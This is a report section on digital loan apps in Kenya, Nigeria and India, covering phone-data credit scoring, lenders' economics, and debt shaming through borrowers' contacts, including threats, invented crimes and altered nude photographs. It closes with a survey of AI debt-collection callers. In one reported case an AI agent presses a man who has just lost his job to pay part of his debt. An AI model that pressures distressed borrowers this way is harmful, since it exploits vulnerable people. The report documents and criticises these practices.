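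The researchers produced about 5,500 features from records of each customer's calls and texts before the switch, without using their content. First they listed events such as calls, texts and movements between phone masts. Then they counted the events by type, for example calls by hour of the day. Finally they calculated statistics on the counts, such as how much they varied and whether they followed a weekly or monthly rhythm. They thought a monthly rhythm might indicate a salary, and steady use might indicate someone who manages money carefully. No single feature had a correlation with repayment stronger than 0.16, though the correlations for age, gender and credit-bureau data were even weaker.

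The usual measure of a scoring model is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Among customers with a credit record, the phone models reached 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models built on bureau data. The phone models did about as well (0.63 to 0.77) for customers with no record, whom a bureau could not have scored.

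But a lender has to use earlier borrowers to predict whether later ones will repay. When Björkegren and Grissen trained the models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the phone models scored only 0.59 to 0.64, though they still beat the bureau models, which scored 0.55 to 0.58. The ordinary logistic model fell from 0.76 to 0.60, probably because it had partly learned patterns peculiar to certain weeks. The test was rough because it used a shorter phone history and only one later period.

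An AUC in the low 0.60s is useful but not impressive. In the researchers' most cautious phone model, the riskiest fifth of customers were 2.8 times as likely to default as the safest fifth. If the firm had accepted only the safer half of customers with credit records, 8.3 per cent would have defaulted under the phone score and 9.7 per cent under the bureau score. Applying these results to loan apps calls for caution, because a phone company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay and a cash lender usually can't, and because Grissen had worked for the credit-scoring company that arranged the data.

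Figures from Kenya support this. The bank data scientist whom Mwesigwa and colleagues interviewed expected a decent model for new borrowers to have a Gini coefficient of at least 0.3 and a good model for returning ones to reach 0.6. In credit scoring, the Gini coefficient equals 2 × AUC − 1, so these correspond to AUCs of 0.65 and 0.80. The difference suggests that a customer's own repayment record predicts repayment much better than phone data does. If so, the case for collecting intrusive data is strongest for the first loan and weakens with each loan repaid.

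A Kenyan bank's product lead complained that scorecards with Ginis of 0.80 to 0.85 still led to default rates of 15 to 30 per cent. Gini measures only how well a model ranks people, so it doesn't support the researchers' calculation that such scores should normally mean defaults of only 3 to 6 per cent. If 30 per cent of applicants would default and the lender accepts nearly everyone, close to 30 per cent of its loans will go bad however good the ranking. The product lead may still have had reason to complain, since the telecoms study shows how far a model's performance can drop in the months after laboratory testing.

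### Borrowers who adapt to the model

A score can also lose accuracy because people learn what it rewards. A data scientist at another Kenyan bank told the Nairobi researchers that the bank had restricted how much account activity could raise a limit because customers had worked out that busy accounts got higher limits.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment that measured this kind of behaviour among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, as a loan app does. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid small weekly rewards instead.

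In the first stage, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time. A 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, quotes some of the offers, such as three shillings for each text sent after 6pm. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. People sent about 24 more texts a week for every US cent offered per text, but called an average of only 0.5 more people for every cent offered per person called during working hours. Incoming calls were harder to fake than outgoing ones, and complicated patterns, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder still.

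The researchers then built into the model how hard each behaviour is to fake. If someone would naturally send x texts, a rule that pays β per text leads them to send about x + β/c, where c measures how hard texting is to fake. Ordinary training fits the model's weights to x, whereas the adjusted method fits them to x + β/c, the behaviour that the weights themselves will provoke. In practice, this puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to fake.

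In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly varied which kind of rule people faced and whether they saw the formula. People who didn't see it mostly guessed wrong, tending to make fewer calls and send more texts when the rule rewarded the opposite. Those who saw it changed their behaviour roughly in the rewarded direction. A later draft, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that disclosing the formula made the ordinary rules perform 23 per cent worse and the adjusted rules 9.3 per cent worse.

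This is helpful evidence against the claim that a lender must keep its scoring secret, but the setting was easier than real lending. The rules used only three features, and the phone data explained just 2 per cent of the variation in income. No loans were at stake, and people had months, not years, to share tricks. The experiment also found a fairness problem that would apply to lending. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to game the rules than those at the 10th, so a score that is easy to game partly rewards skill at gaming.

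### Bias and explanations

A model that is accurate on average can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites research by Fuster and colleagues in which machine-learned credit scores predicted better than traditional ones but produced wider racial disparities. It also cites Ustun and colleagues, who found that reversing a refusal was harder for borrowers with low incomes, little education or high debts.

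Neither finding comes from loan apps in Nigeria, Kenya or India, but the Nairobi fieldwork shows two ways such apps can go wrong. Moonshot treated a phone as suspicious if it had sent many applications under several numbers. This makes sense as a check for fraud, but it can flag people in rural areas and on low incomes, who often share phones. Phone companies also reissue old numbers, so a new owner can inherit a stranger's default. An engineer described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had taken digital loans. Both mistakes are most likely to hurt the people lenders say they want to include.

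More data can make such problems harder to spot. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that with so many pairs of data points, some will correlate without one causing the other, and that these can't be identified by mathematics alone. The primer repeats an allegation that the scoring firm Lenddo refused applicants who were Facebook friends with someone who had repaid late. Björkegren and Grissen left out whom each customer called because they were reluctant to let a person's contacts affect their chances of a loan. Their models still did better than the credit bureau's data.

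*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) distinguishes credit scoring, which analyses a person's finances, from the social scoring prohibited by the European Union's AI Act, which uses behaviour from unrelated parts of life. Loan apps that score people on their contacts or installed apps come uncomfortably close to social scoring. The paper also argues that decisions should be justifiable, not just explainable. A lender could truthfully explain that it refused someone for saving contacts without surnames, but that would be a poor reason to refuse a loan.

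Explanations are still worth having, and many lenders should be able to produce them easily. In a logistic model with fewer than 20 features, the lender can look up which features raised the applicant's risk most. Mutiso argues that lenders should give a plain-language reason for every automated refusal. He also wants them to demand error rates for each group of customers and evidence of bias testing from their suppliers, and says a lender that doesn't ask "is choosing not to know". As head of a lenders' association, he has an interest in standards that licensed firms can meet and unlicensed ones can't. But his list suggests that many lenders don't have these error rates or test results.

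### The lender's arithmetic

Whether a model is good enough depends on what the lender charges and what it can recover. Suppose it charges a fee f for each unit of money lent, a share p of borrowers default, and it recovers a share r of the principal from those who do. Its expected profit per unit lent is

(1 − p)f − p(1 − r).

The first term is the fee from borrowers who repay, and the second is the principal lost on those who don't. Setting the profit to zero gives the highest default rate the lender can bear:

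p = f / (f + 1 − r).

| Fee | Break-even default rate, nothing recovered | Break-even default rate, half recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13% | 23% |
| 35% | 26% | 41% |

The formula leaves out the cost of the lender's own borrowing, its staff and its checks on applicants. If these come to 5 per cent of the loan, the break-even default rate at a 15 per cent fee drops from 13 to about 9 per cent. Collection costs money too, so r should be what remains after paying the collectors.

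Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest fee that covers a given default rate: f = p(1 − r)/(1 − p). The Kenyan product lead put defaults on first loans in the mass market at 20 to 30 per cent. With no recovery, a lender would need a fee of 25 to 43 per cent to break even on those loans alone. If it recovered half the principal on defaulted loans, the fee needed would fall to between 12.5 and 21 per cent.

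Lenders don't have to break even on first loans, though. For example, a lender that charges a 15 per cent fee on first loans of KES 500, and recovers nothing from the 20 per cent of borrowers who default, loses an average of 40 shillings per loan. If the four in five who repay then borrow KES 2,000 each at the same fee rate, and 10 per cent of them default, the lender earns an average of 70 shillings per second loan, or 56 for every person who took a first loan. After two rounds, it is 16 shillings ahead per first-time borrower. The product lead described the same strategy as using "the good customers to take care of the bad customers". Reliable borrowers therefore keep paying for other people's defaults well after they have shown that they repay.

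### Fees as yearly rates

The fee on a loan of a few weeks looks much larger as a yearly rate, and there are two common ways to convert it. The simple rate multiplies a monthly fee by 12, as if the borrower paid the fee and borrowed the same sum again each month. The compounded rate assumes that each fee is added to the next loan.

| Loan | Price | Simple yearly rate | Compounded yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
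| Worked example, lower fee | 15% a month | 180% | 435% |
| Worked example, higher fee | 35% a month | 420% | about 3,560% |
| Lender in the Nigerian trial | 15–22% a month | 180–264% | 435–987% |
| Two-year Nigerian loan | about 9.5% a month | 114% | 198% |

Someone who borrows once for a month at 15 per cent pays 15 per cent, and hardly anyone could roll over a loan at 35 per cent for a year. Yearly rates are still needed to compare an app with a bank, and they matter to people who borrow month after month.

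Nairametrics, a Nigerian business news site, reported the two-year loan. A digital lender offered a customer ₦2.5 million, to be repaid at ₦268,230 a month for 24 months. The repayments total ₦6.4 million, more than two and a half times the loan. Nairametrics put the compounded interest rate at 198 per cent a year. Without compounding, the annual rate is 114 per cent, and a lender that divided the total interest by the original loan and then by two could advertise 79 per cent. Since all three figures describe the same loan, a rule that makes lenders state "the interest rate" does little for borrowers unless it says how to calculate the rate.

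Readers commenting under the article complained of higher prices, with interest of 35 to 50 per cent, and one said that a loan of ₦45,000 had led to a debt of more than ₦70,000. Another complained that some small apps did not pay out the full loan. When a lender deducts the fee in advance, the real price is higher than the stated one. With a 35 per cent fee, a borrower who owes 100 receives only 65, so the fee is about 54 per cent of the money received. These complaints are unverified, but they suggest that the 35 per cent example isn't far-fetched.

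Prices in Kenya are harder to establish. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite accusations of yearly rates above 100 per cent. Susan Auma Mang'eni, a senior Kenyan official, said some digital lenders charged as much as 10 per cent a day. At that rate, the interest would equal the loan after ten days. She was defending a government loan scheme that competes with these lenders, so her figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a typical price.

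### High fees and hard collection in place of accurate scoring

The break-even formula implies that a lender can survive with a poor model if it charges enough or collects debts aggressively enough, though this is an inference from the arithmetic and not a finding about any particular lender. At a 15 per cent fee and with no recovery, a lender has to keep defaults below 13 per cent, which requires careful selection or unusually reliable customers. At a 35 per cent fee, with half the principal recovered, it can break even with about two in five borrowers defaulting, so it could probably accept most applicants without much of a model.

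In the telecoms study, the phone score cut defaults to 8.3 per cent, from 9.7 per cent with the bureau score. If the lender recovered nothing from defaulters, that would lower the break-even fee from 10.7 to 9.1 per cent. A lender that kept the bureau score could get the same benefit by recovering about 16 per cent of the principal from defaulters, and recovering half would lower the fee to 5.4 per cent. So a lender that can press borrowers cheaply may well earn more by improving collection than by improving its model.

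Gbemi Adelekan, president of Nigeria's Money Lenders Association, told Nairametrics that denying apps access to contact lists would push many lenders to start using credit bureaus. His remark suggests that some had been relying on contacts instead of checking whether applicants had unpaid loans elsewhere. It doesn't show whether they used the contacts mainly to score borrowers or to collect debts.

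Kenya's Hustler Fund, a digital loan scheme the government launched in November 2022, had neither strict scoring nor strong penalties. Its first loans were as small as KES 500 for 14 days. A telecoms manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that existing scoring systems excluded most of the population, so the scheme ignored two factors they usually consider, gambling and account turnover. The president also announced that credit bureaus would not list defaulters. A civil rights group later reported a default rate of 68.3 per cent. If defaulters repaid nothing, a lender would need to charge a fee of about 215 per cent to break even at that rate. The fund's losses don't show how much each change mattered, because the scheme relaxed scoring and penalties together and, according to the manager, the companies involved saw it more as a political promise than a business.

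### Training on loans repaid under threat

Harsh collection also affects the data used to train the next model, although this too is an inference that none of the studies described here tested. Loan files usually record that a borrower repaid, but not why. If collectors threatened some of the borrowers, a model trained on those files learns to predict who pays under pressure as well as who can comfortably afford the loan.

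A lender might have two types of borrower. Eighty per cent of type A repay unprompted and a quarter of the rest repay after threats, for a total of 85 per cent. Only 60 per cent of type B repay unprompted, but three-quarters of the rest repay after threats, for a total of 90 per cent. The model rates B as safer, even though A would be safer without threats. Type B might be people who fear the opinion of a strict employer or a large family, and a model could pick this up from phone data without anyone at the lender intending it. For example, the number of people someone calls regularly might predict repayment partly because it measures how many people a collector could embarrass them in front of.

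Such a model would direct more credit to people who are easy to frighten. It would also hide some of the harm, because a borrower who skipped rent or took another loan to stop the calls appears in the data as a success. If a regulator then stopped the threats, the lender's scores would suddenly become less accurate, and defaults would rise, most of all among customers like B. Some of the losses would come from having trained the model on coerced repayments, but the lender could cite its losses as proof that the rule was damaging access to credit.

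A simple partial remedy is for a lender to record when it first contacts a borrower about a late payment, and to count only loans repaid before then as freely repaid. But people who have heard what an app does to late payers may still pay on time out of fear. Borrowers may also owe several lenders and choose whom to pay first, as Moonshot's early customers did. If they pay the most frightening lender first, a lender that doesn't threaten anyone will see worse repayment from the same people, and its model will learn to refuse them.

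### Whether better scoring lowers prices

Lenders can reply that accurate scoring makes cheaper credit possible. Fewer defaults leave reliable borrowers with fewer losses to cover, and a lender that can identify those borrowers can charge them less. Adelekan blamed high rates on risk and funding costs, pointing out that many customers have no steady income and that most loan apps can't take deposits, so they have to borrow from banks.

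The logic is sound but limited. The telecoms study supports its first step, since phone data reduced defaults among the customers a lender would accept. But the saving was modest. If the lender recovered nothing from defaulted loans, the break-even fee fell by 1.6 percentage points. Scoring can also reduce only the part of the price that covers defaults. In the Nigerian trial described earlier, about 7 per cent of loans defaulted. The lender would have needed a fee of 7.5 per cent to cover those losses, even if it recovered nothing, but it charged 15 to 22 per cent a month. The rest went on funding, running costs and profit, which a perfect model would not have removed.

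A lender also has little reason to pass the saving on unless borrowers can compare prices and take their good repayment record to another lender. Mutiso wants customers to be able to take their scoring data with them, and calls a repayment history "the borrower's asset, not the lender's". At present the lender that holds the history knows better than its rivals who repays, and can keep charging a reliable customer the price of a risky one.

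Direct evidence on prices is missing. Björkegren and Grissen compared default rates, not what customers paid, and the Nairobi experiment made no loans. *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) suggests that alternative data could extend credit at fair rates, but it tests its models on synthetic data, which can't show what real lenders would charge.

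## How lenders collect debts through a borrower's contacts

When a borrower falls behind on an app loan, the lender has nothing to seize, and the debt is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Many lenders instead use debt shaming, in which they pressure the borrower to pay by telling relatives, friends or employers about the debt, often with insults or false accusations. Borrowers in Kenya, Nigeria and India describe much the same sequence, though the most extreme cases in this report come from India.

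### From reminders to altered photographs

Collection starts with reminders, sometimes before the loan is due. Bhumi Sinha, of Mumbai, borrowed for seven days from the app Asan Loan when her salary was late. The calls began on the fifth day and soon passed 50 a day, according to *Fraud, intimidation, suicide* (2023), a report by the Indian news site Newslaundry. Other borrowers didn't know when their loans were due. Hillary Manjeshwar, of Pune, told Newslaundry (2022) that she thought she had 90 days to repay ₹27,500. The fine print gave her 15 to 30. After she missed the date, she got 50 to 100 calls from different numbers.

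Next, the lender threatens to tell other people. John Bigingi, a 42-year-old Kenyan taxi driver, borrowed 8,200 shillings ($72) for 14 days from the lender iPesa. Just after the 14 days ended, he received a text in capital letters warning that 50 of his contacts, and his emergency contacts, would start receiving "20 calls and 15 messages" at exactly 6 p.m. It told him to "pay now to avoid embarrassment". Bigingi showed the text to the Thomson Reuters Foundation in November 2021, and its news site Context reported that the lender then called his brother and his wife, who hadn't known about the loan. iPesa did not respond to requests for comment.

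Some messages to contacts are fairly restrained. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya’s Rogue Digital Lenders Under Fire for Debt Shaming and Privacy Breaches* describes one sent to the contacts of a customer of the Kenyan lender Chapeo Capital. It stated the debt of 1,720 shillings and asked the contacts to "urge them to pay NOW". Other messages attack the borrower's character. Zikoko reports the case of Jalaal (a pseudonym), an unemployed Nigerian graduate whose lender told everyone on his WhatsApp, including old classmates, neighbours and distant relatives, that he was a chronic debtor and a fraud. In Odeyinka's *FG Investigates Loan Apps Offering “Sharp Sharp” Credit*, Vincent Olatunji, who heads Nigeria's data protection commission, confirms that lenders contact family and friends, share personal images and send defamatory messages.

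In India, some lenders accused borrowers of serious crimes. Sujay, a borrower in Odisha, said a lender had told his contacts that he had raped an eight-year-old girl. He had borrowed ₹130,000, and the harassment stopped only after he paid ₹350,000.

Collectors also send altered photographs, typically with the borrower's face on a naked body. This happened to Sinha. She told Newslaundry that she borrowed from 60 apps in about two months to keep up with a first loan of ₹47,000, and that her debts reached ₹1.6 million. Two of the apps sent pictures of her and her daughter to her whole contact list and threatened to put them on pornographic sites. She went to the police in February 2022 and says that an inspector mocked her. Two days later, people she knew told her they had received nude images of her. Newslaundry's earlier report traces her troubles to an app called Fortune Now, not Asan Loan,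 but both accounts could be right because she borrowed from so many apps.

Threats may continue even after a borrower has repaid in full. Sharma, in *Mumbai Crime*, describes a 23-year-old man from Nanded who repaid a loan of ₹60,000. The people behind the loan then blackmailed him by altering photographs of his relatives and threatening to circulate them. He made 255 payments over 18 months, and his family lost more than ₹5.6 million.

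### How lenders organised the work

Nneka, a former collector for a major Nigerian digital lender, told Zikoko that she received the details of 50 to 70 late borrowers every day. Collectors had daily targets of ₦150,000 to ₦240,000, and the company quickly sacked those who missed them. To meet these targets, a collector had to recover an average of roughly ₦2,100 to ₦4,800 per borrower. An eight-hour shift would allow seven to ten minutes for each borrower, leaving little time to work out a repayment plan. When borrowers told Nneka to do her worst, she insulted them or threatened to send their picture to their friends, and some then started begging.

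Collectors can work a long way from the people they call. In April 2026, police from Kerala, in southern India, traced callers who had harassed a dental student's teacher to an office in Noida, near Delhi, where about 40 people worked. Rediff's *Kerala Student Death* (2026) reports that the callers used SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and connect internet calls to the mobile network. When the teacher blocked one number, the calls came from others. Most of the numbers were inactive when police checked them, but police found the office through one that still worked. Rediff links the three men arrested there to an app called Instant Funds, while Onmanorama's *Dental student's suicide* (2026) links them to InstaPay, so it is unclear whether the office collected for one app or several.

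Police in Hyderabad told Newslaundry that they had raided about nine call centres in three cities, where staff used software that made internet calls look like ordinary mobile calls. Blocking numbers is little use against such software. Bharat Motwani, a borrower in Gujarat, said he had blocked 2,321 numbers and received more than 7,000 messages.

These methods also make prosecution difficult. Police in Cyberabad, which covers part of greater Hyderabad, registered 661 cases over illegal loan apps and harassment by recovery agents between 2022 and June 2026. *Cyberabad Cracks Down on Loan App Frauds* (Desai, 2026) reports that police filed 18 chargesheets and disposed of 478 cases, while 165 remain under investigation. These figures add up to 661, so the 478 cases apparently closed without charges. If so, only about one in 28 completed investigations led to charges.

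Some collectors probably worked from shared scripts. Newslaundry printed messages about three men who had each borrowed through a different app. Two of the messages accused the borrower of living off the prostitution of his mother and other women in his family, and two accused him of raping a small child. The lenders may have hired the same agency, or collectors may have taken the wording with them when they changed jobs.

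### The BBC's undercover investigation

In October 2023 the BBC released *The Trap: India's Deadliest Scam*, a documentary based on an 18-month investigation. A former recovery agent secretly filmed inside call centres in Delhi and Noida. The journalists also interviewed borrowers and bereaved families, and posed as potential investors to question people who ran the business.

The footage showed agents threatening and insulting borrowers. One agent suggested that a borrower sell "their sister, house or land" to pay, and a manager said he would go to any extent to recover a loan. The reporter later told Newslaundry she was surprised that about 70% of the call-centre workers were women.

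A manager told the supposed investor that agents learned to look for a borrower's weak points. Prabal reports in *Instant loan apps* that the manager said everyone has at least one contact who "can utterly destroy their life". This helps explain why a lender would want the whole address book instead of two references. The manager may have been exaggerating to impress an investor, so the film of agents at work is stronger evidence, but it covers only a few workplaces and can't show how typical they were.

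The BBC traced Asan Loan to a man who headed at least four call centres, according to The Quint's *‘From Harassment to Suicides’*. Police had opened cases against him for extortion and abetment of suicide, among other offences, but his whereabouts were unknown. The investigation also led to a businessman in Hong Kong, who told the undercover reporter that his company was among the three largest in the Indian market and paid no local taxes. He too thought the reporter was an investor, so he had reason to overstate the company's size.

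### Counting the deaths

The film's best-known figure is that at least 60 people in India killed themselves after abuse by loan-app collectors. Newslaundry and Prabal repeat it, The Quint calls the deaths alleged, and GIJN's *Spyware Deals, China’s Border Encroachment, Toxic Cough Syrup* attributes the number to the BBC. None of them explains what period the BBC's count covered, whether it used police files or press reports, or how the BBC decided that harassment had led to a death.

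Pravin Kalaiselvan, who runs a cybercrime charity called SaveThem India Foundation, said in September 2022 that there had been at least 64 deaths in the previous year. Newslaundry doesn't explain his method either. The BBC's total, published a year later, was lower, which suggests that both are counts of known cases and that the compilers knew of different cases or used different criteria. A police official in Hyderabad put the number in Telangana state alone at eight in 2021.

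The true number could be higher, since families may not know about a debt or may hide it. The South First's *How lack of data hampers action against illegal digital loan apps* says that abuse by loan apps gets wide attention only when someone dies, and even then the cause can be hard to establish. Police found that collectors had threatened the Kerala student, who died in April 2026 after borrowing ₹15,000. But his family said his death had nothing to do with loan apps and blamed teachers at his college, whom they accused of harassing him over his caste and complexion. Lawyers for the main accused, a former head of department, pointed to the collectors' threats. Both kinds of pressure may have contributed, but a count must either include the death or leave it out. The figure of 60 is therefore best understood as the number of deaths the BBC linked to harassment, which may differ from the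 number harassment caused.

### What software did and what people did

Software copied borrowers' contacts and helped lenders choose whom to target. Ramesh and colleagues report that lenders analysed these entries to identify the people closest to each borrower, and were sometimes wrong. This probably meant searching for names such as "Mum" or "Boss". Software also made it easy to send one message to hundreds of people. Motwani said that obscene, altered pictures of him had gone to 231 contacts.

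People wrote the threats and accusations and made the abusive calls, and managers set the targets. In some cases it's hard to tell whether a person or software did the work. The exact numbers and the deadline in Bigingi's text look like an automated schedule, but a collector could have made them up to frighten him. He described calls to his closest relatives, not the hundreds threatened in the text.

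Local moneylenders harass borrowers' families too, but they have to know a borrower's neighbours and visit them. A call centre can reach a borrower's boss, cousins and former classmates in one afternoon without knowing anything about them beforehand. The software lets lenders harass far more people with less effort. But people, rather than a scoring model, decided to call someone a rapist, so the software gives the deployer little excuse.

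### People who never borrowed

The people in a borrower's contact list never installed the app, agreed to its terms or received any money. They have no contract with the lender to complain under, and a complaints desk for customers may not recognise them. They have no loan of their own to repay, so to try to end the harassment they can only pay the borrower's debt, put pressure on the borrower, or go to the police or a data protection authority.

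Deccan Chronicle's *Loan App Harassment Case Filed In Boduppal* (2026) describes a 42-year-old woman in Telangana who received calls from several international numbers on 30 and 31 August 2026 about a relative's loan. She explained that the loan wasn't hers, but the callers kept demanding payment. They then threatened her with altered nude photographs of her daughter, who is a minor.

Kalaiselvan told The News Minute that women are the main targets. Men made up 506 of the 661 victims recorded by Cyberabad police, but most borrowers are also men. Agarwal (2026), in *Digital Credit Without Limits*, a report for the consumer group Moneylife Foundation, puts men's share of lending by India's app-based finance companies at 82 per cent by value. Women made up 23 per cent of the Cyberabad victims, so they were slightly over-represented, although comparing one police district with national lending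 is rough. Police records may also hide some of the harm to women. In one case Kalaiselvan described, collectors took a picture of a defaulter's wife from his phone and turned it into pornography. If the husband reports such a case, the police may count only him.

Feyisara Owojuyigbe Bantale, a Nigerian consumer lawyer, told Zikoko that borrowers tend to keep quiet because they feel in the wrong for owing money. Contacts who owe nothing have less reason to feel that way, which makes it easier for them to complain. In Kerala, the teacher whose number the student had given as a reference made the complaint that led to the first arrests. But the student's death had set off protests across the state, so the police probably put more effort into that complaint than they would into an ordinary one.

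### Why shame works as security

A lender can secure a loan by threatening to damage the borrower's reputation. A reputation can't be resold like gold or a motorbike, but the threat can work if the borrower would lose enough. Borrowers who have the money will tend to pay if they expect exposure to hurt them more than repaying the debt. That is true of a great many people when the loan is $15 or $70. One man whom Ramesh and colleagues interviewed lost friends and then his job after a lender sent his photograph and loan details to people he knew. The South China Morning Post's *In India, string of suicides linked to digital loan sharks* describes a factory worker whose boss pushed him out after he defaulted on an app loan.

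The threat also takes little effort once the lender has the contacts, but it loses much of its force once the lender carries it out. Bigingi had less to protect after his wife knew. This gives collectors a reason to escalate gradually, with a warning first, then a call to one relative, then a message to everyone. It also gives them a reason to lie. Owing a few thousand rupees isn't very shameful, so threatening to reveal the debt puts only limited pressure on a borrower. By inventing a crime or altering a photograph, the collector gets something new to threaten the borrower with, even after the loan is repaid, as happened to the man from Nanded.

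Shaming works best on borrowers who have a reputation to lose and someone to borrow from. Ayodeji, a Nigerian gambler who borrowed up to ₦1 million from 20 apps, told Zikoko that they had threatened to post his obituary. He wasn't frightened and repaid only the lenders he felt like repaying. Other borrowers are frightened but don't have the money. Sinha took out more loans, so some of what her lenders collected came from other lenders.

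### The claim that only rogue lenders did it

Lenders' associations have blamed the abuse on a few bad firms. In the Context report, Kevin Mutiso, who chairs the Kenyan association, apologised to borrowers for their "horrible experiences" but said "rogue and unscrupulous lenders" were responsible. His association had 25 members at the time, in a market of more than 120 lenders, so he could speak for only a minority.

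The claim is plausible if it means that some lenders behave much worse than others. The harshest thing the Nigerian lender in the trial described earlier did to defaulters was to refuse them more credit. An investor in Indian lending apps told the Moneylife Foundation that the worst practices are now concentrated among several thousand small finance companies that the Reserve Bank of India doesn't regularly inspect. The investor has an interest in defending the larger firms, and was speaking mainly about prices.

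Some abusive lenders were licensed. Kenya's data protection commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told TechTrendsKE that complaints had fallen, but that her office had asked the central bank to cancel the certificates of repeat offenders. The request concerned two lenders, both licensed. In India, borrowers told the Moneylife Foundation's debt counsellors about aggressive recovery and persistent harassment by lenders that were registered with the Reserve Bank or ran apps for registered companies. Indian rules forbid recovery agents from telling a borrower's family, employer or neighbours about a debt. People who seek debt counselling have probably had worse experiences than most borrowers, so these cases show that abuse occurs among licensed lenders but not how common it is.

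Zikoko notes that company policy often forbids threats, but recovery targets make threats hard to avoid. Nneka's account suggests that a lender can then blame each abusive call on a rogue employee, even though the lender set the target and sacks people who miss it.

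## Automated callers and generated images in debt collection

Software now does part of the work that Nneka and the call-centre staff in Noida did. It selects borrowers to call, prompts human callers and sometimes holds the whole conversation. In a large experiment in China, AI callers recovered less money than people did, but they were scripted systems from 2021 and 2022. If each call costs almost nothing, even an unpersuasive caller can be worth using, and lenders have a reason to call far more often.

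### What AI systems do for collectors

Some systems choose whom to contact and how, but people do the talking. DPDzero, a Bengaluru start-up that collects for more than 30 lenders, advertises software that selects a strategy for each borrower. It reports 140,000 calls a day, without separating AI calls from human ones. Shaikh's *Loan Recovery* (2025) describes one of its human callers, Manoj, whose screen read "Borrower sentiment: distressed" after the borrower told an automated phone line that his daughter was in hospital. Manoj began by asking about the daughter, and by the end of the call the borrower had agreed to repay in the coming weeks.

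Independent evidence suggests that software can be good at selecting borrowers to call. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment by Zhou in which repayment rose when an algorithm, rather than collection officers, chose whom to call. A registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection*, lists 7,839 borrowers. The same human team called both groups, so the trial did not test AI callers.

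Software can also choose what to say to borrowers. *A Diverse and Effective Retrieval-Based Debt Collection System with Expert Knowledge* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese system developed with staff from China Merchants Bank's credit card centre. The system selects each reply from a library of scripts based on real collection conversations.

In India, AI agents also speak to borrowers. DPDzero's *Our Voice AI, Your Collections* advertises an agent called Tara that takes promises to pay, sends payment links and switches between six languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. Shaikh listened to an AI agent speaking in Hindi to a man who had missed an instalment. When it asked whether his income had changed, he said he had lost his job. The agent warned him about his credit score and asked for at least 30 per cent of the payment, and he agreed to pay part.

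The best outside evidence of scale in India comes from a security failure. David (2026), in *AI Debt Collection Flaws*, reports that the researcher Eaton Zveare got into the AI call centre of CreditNirvana, an Indian collection platform, using a secret key left in the code of its web page. The system held 315,000 recorded calls to customers of one lender, Aditya Birla Capital Finance. That number shows that a large licensed lender was using such a system well beyond a small pilot, though it doesn't show how long the calls took to accumulate or how many people received them.

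Companies make bolder claims. CreditNirvana (2026) said in October that its new software completes 60 to 70 per cent of "collection journeys" without human involvement, at 40 per cent lower cost. Those journeys may include many people who pay after one reminder. According to a Microsoft customer story, another Indian firm, Saarthi AI, cut the cost of collection per account by 60 to 90 per cent and late payment by 15 to 30 per cent compared with human-driven collection. The story is marketing, and Microsoft supplies some of the technology.

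Cline (2026), in *AI debt collector rakes in R10m per month*, reports more detailed figures from the South African firm Nutun, whose AI agent Zoey made over 1.8 million calls in a month. The headline figure is R10 million, but Nutun's chief analytics officer put that month's collections at almost R7 million, or less than R4 a call. He also estimated that Zoey makes 90,000 calls and talks for 230 hours in a day. That averages about nine seconds a call, so most calls presumably reach nobody or end almost at once.

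None of these figures comes from Kenya or Nigeria. They also mostly cover established lenders and collection firms, which have more reason to publicise their methods than the operators of apps that threaten customers.

### Altered and generated images

Abusive collectors could use AI to make false pictures of borrowers, but the altered photographs described earlier don't prove that they do. The fake nudes of Bhumi Sinha date from February 2022, before image generators were widely available, and could have been made with ordinary editing software. In more recent cases, such as the threats over a girl in Telangana in August 2026, the callers could have used either AI or editing software. Investigators would probably have to examine the callers' computers to know which.

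Image generators plausibly matter because they save effort. Someone editing a picture by hand needs some skill, a suitable second photograph and time for each victim. A generator can work from one clear photograph of a face, which a loan app may already hold from its identity check. A call centre could then make a fake picture of every late borrower, when before it might have made only a few. The threat alone may be enough, because a borrower who knows how easy such pictures are to make has good reason to believe it.

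### AI callers against human callers

Choi and colleagues studied an online lender in China with about 10 million active users, mostly young people with short credit histories. Their data cover more than 22 million late debts that entered collection between April 2021 and December 2022. The lender had introduced AI callers in 2018 and used them alongside more than 2,000 people.

In one experiment, the lender randomly selected 10 per cent of the larger debts owed each month by borrowers who were late for the second time. AI called half of these borrowers from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. People called the other half throughout.

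The researchers also studied small debts, using a company rule that normally kept a debt with AI for good if the borrower owed no more than 300 yuan (about $42). People took over slightly larger debts by the sixth day. They compared debts just above and just below the 300-yuan line, using a sample of over a million. Most debts just above the line also started with AI, so this comparison understates the early gap between AI and human collectors.

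They measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, counting later payments for slightly less.

| Days after the due date | Shortfall when AI called for four days, then people | Shortfall when AI kept the debt (small debts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| 30 | 0.8 points | 9 points |
| 360 | 0.7 points | about 5 points |

In the randomised experiment, the shortfall reached 12 points on the fifth day and shrank quickly once people took over, but it never quite closed. Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss their next monthly payment, by 2.3 points on a base of 60 per cent. When the first call came from a less effective human caller, such as a new employee or someone calling at a weekend, the shortfall mostly disappeared within days. Those callers still did much better than AI, so the results don't rule out that a person as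 ineffective as AI would do as much lasting harm.

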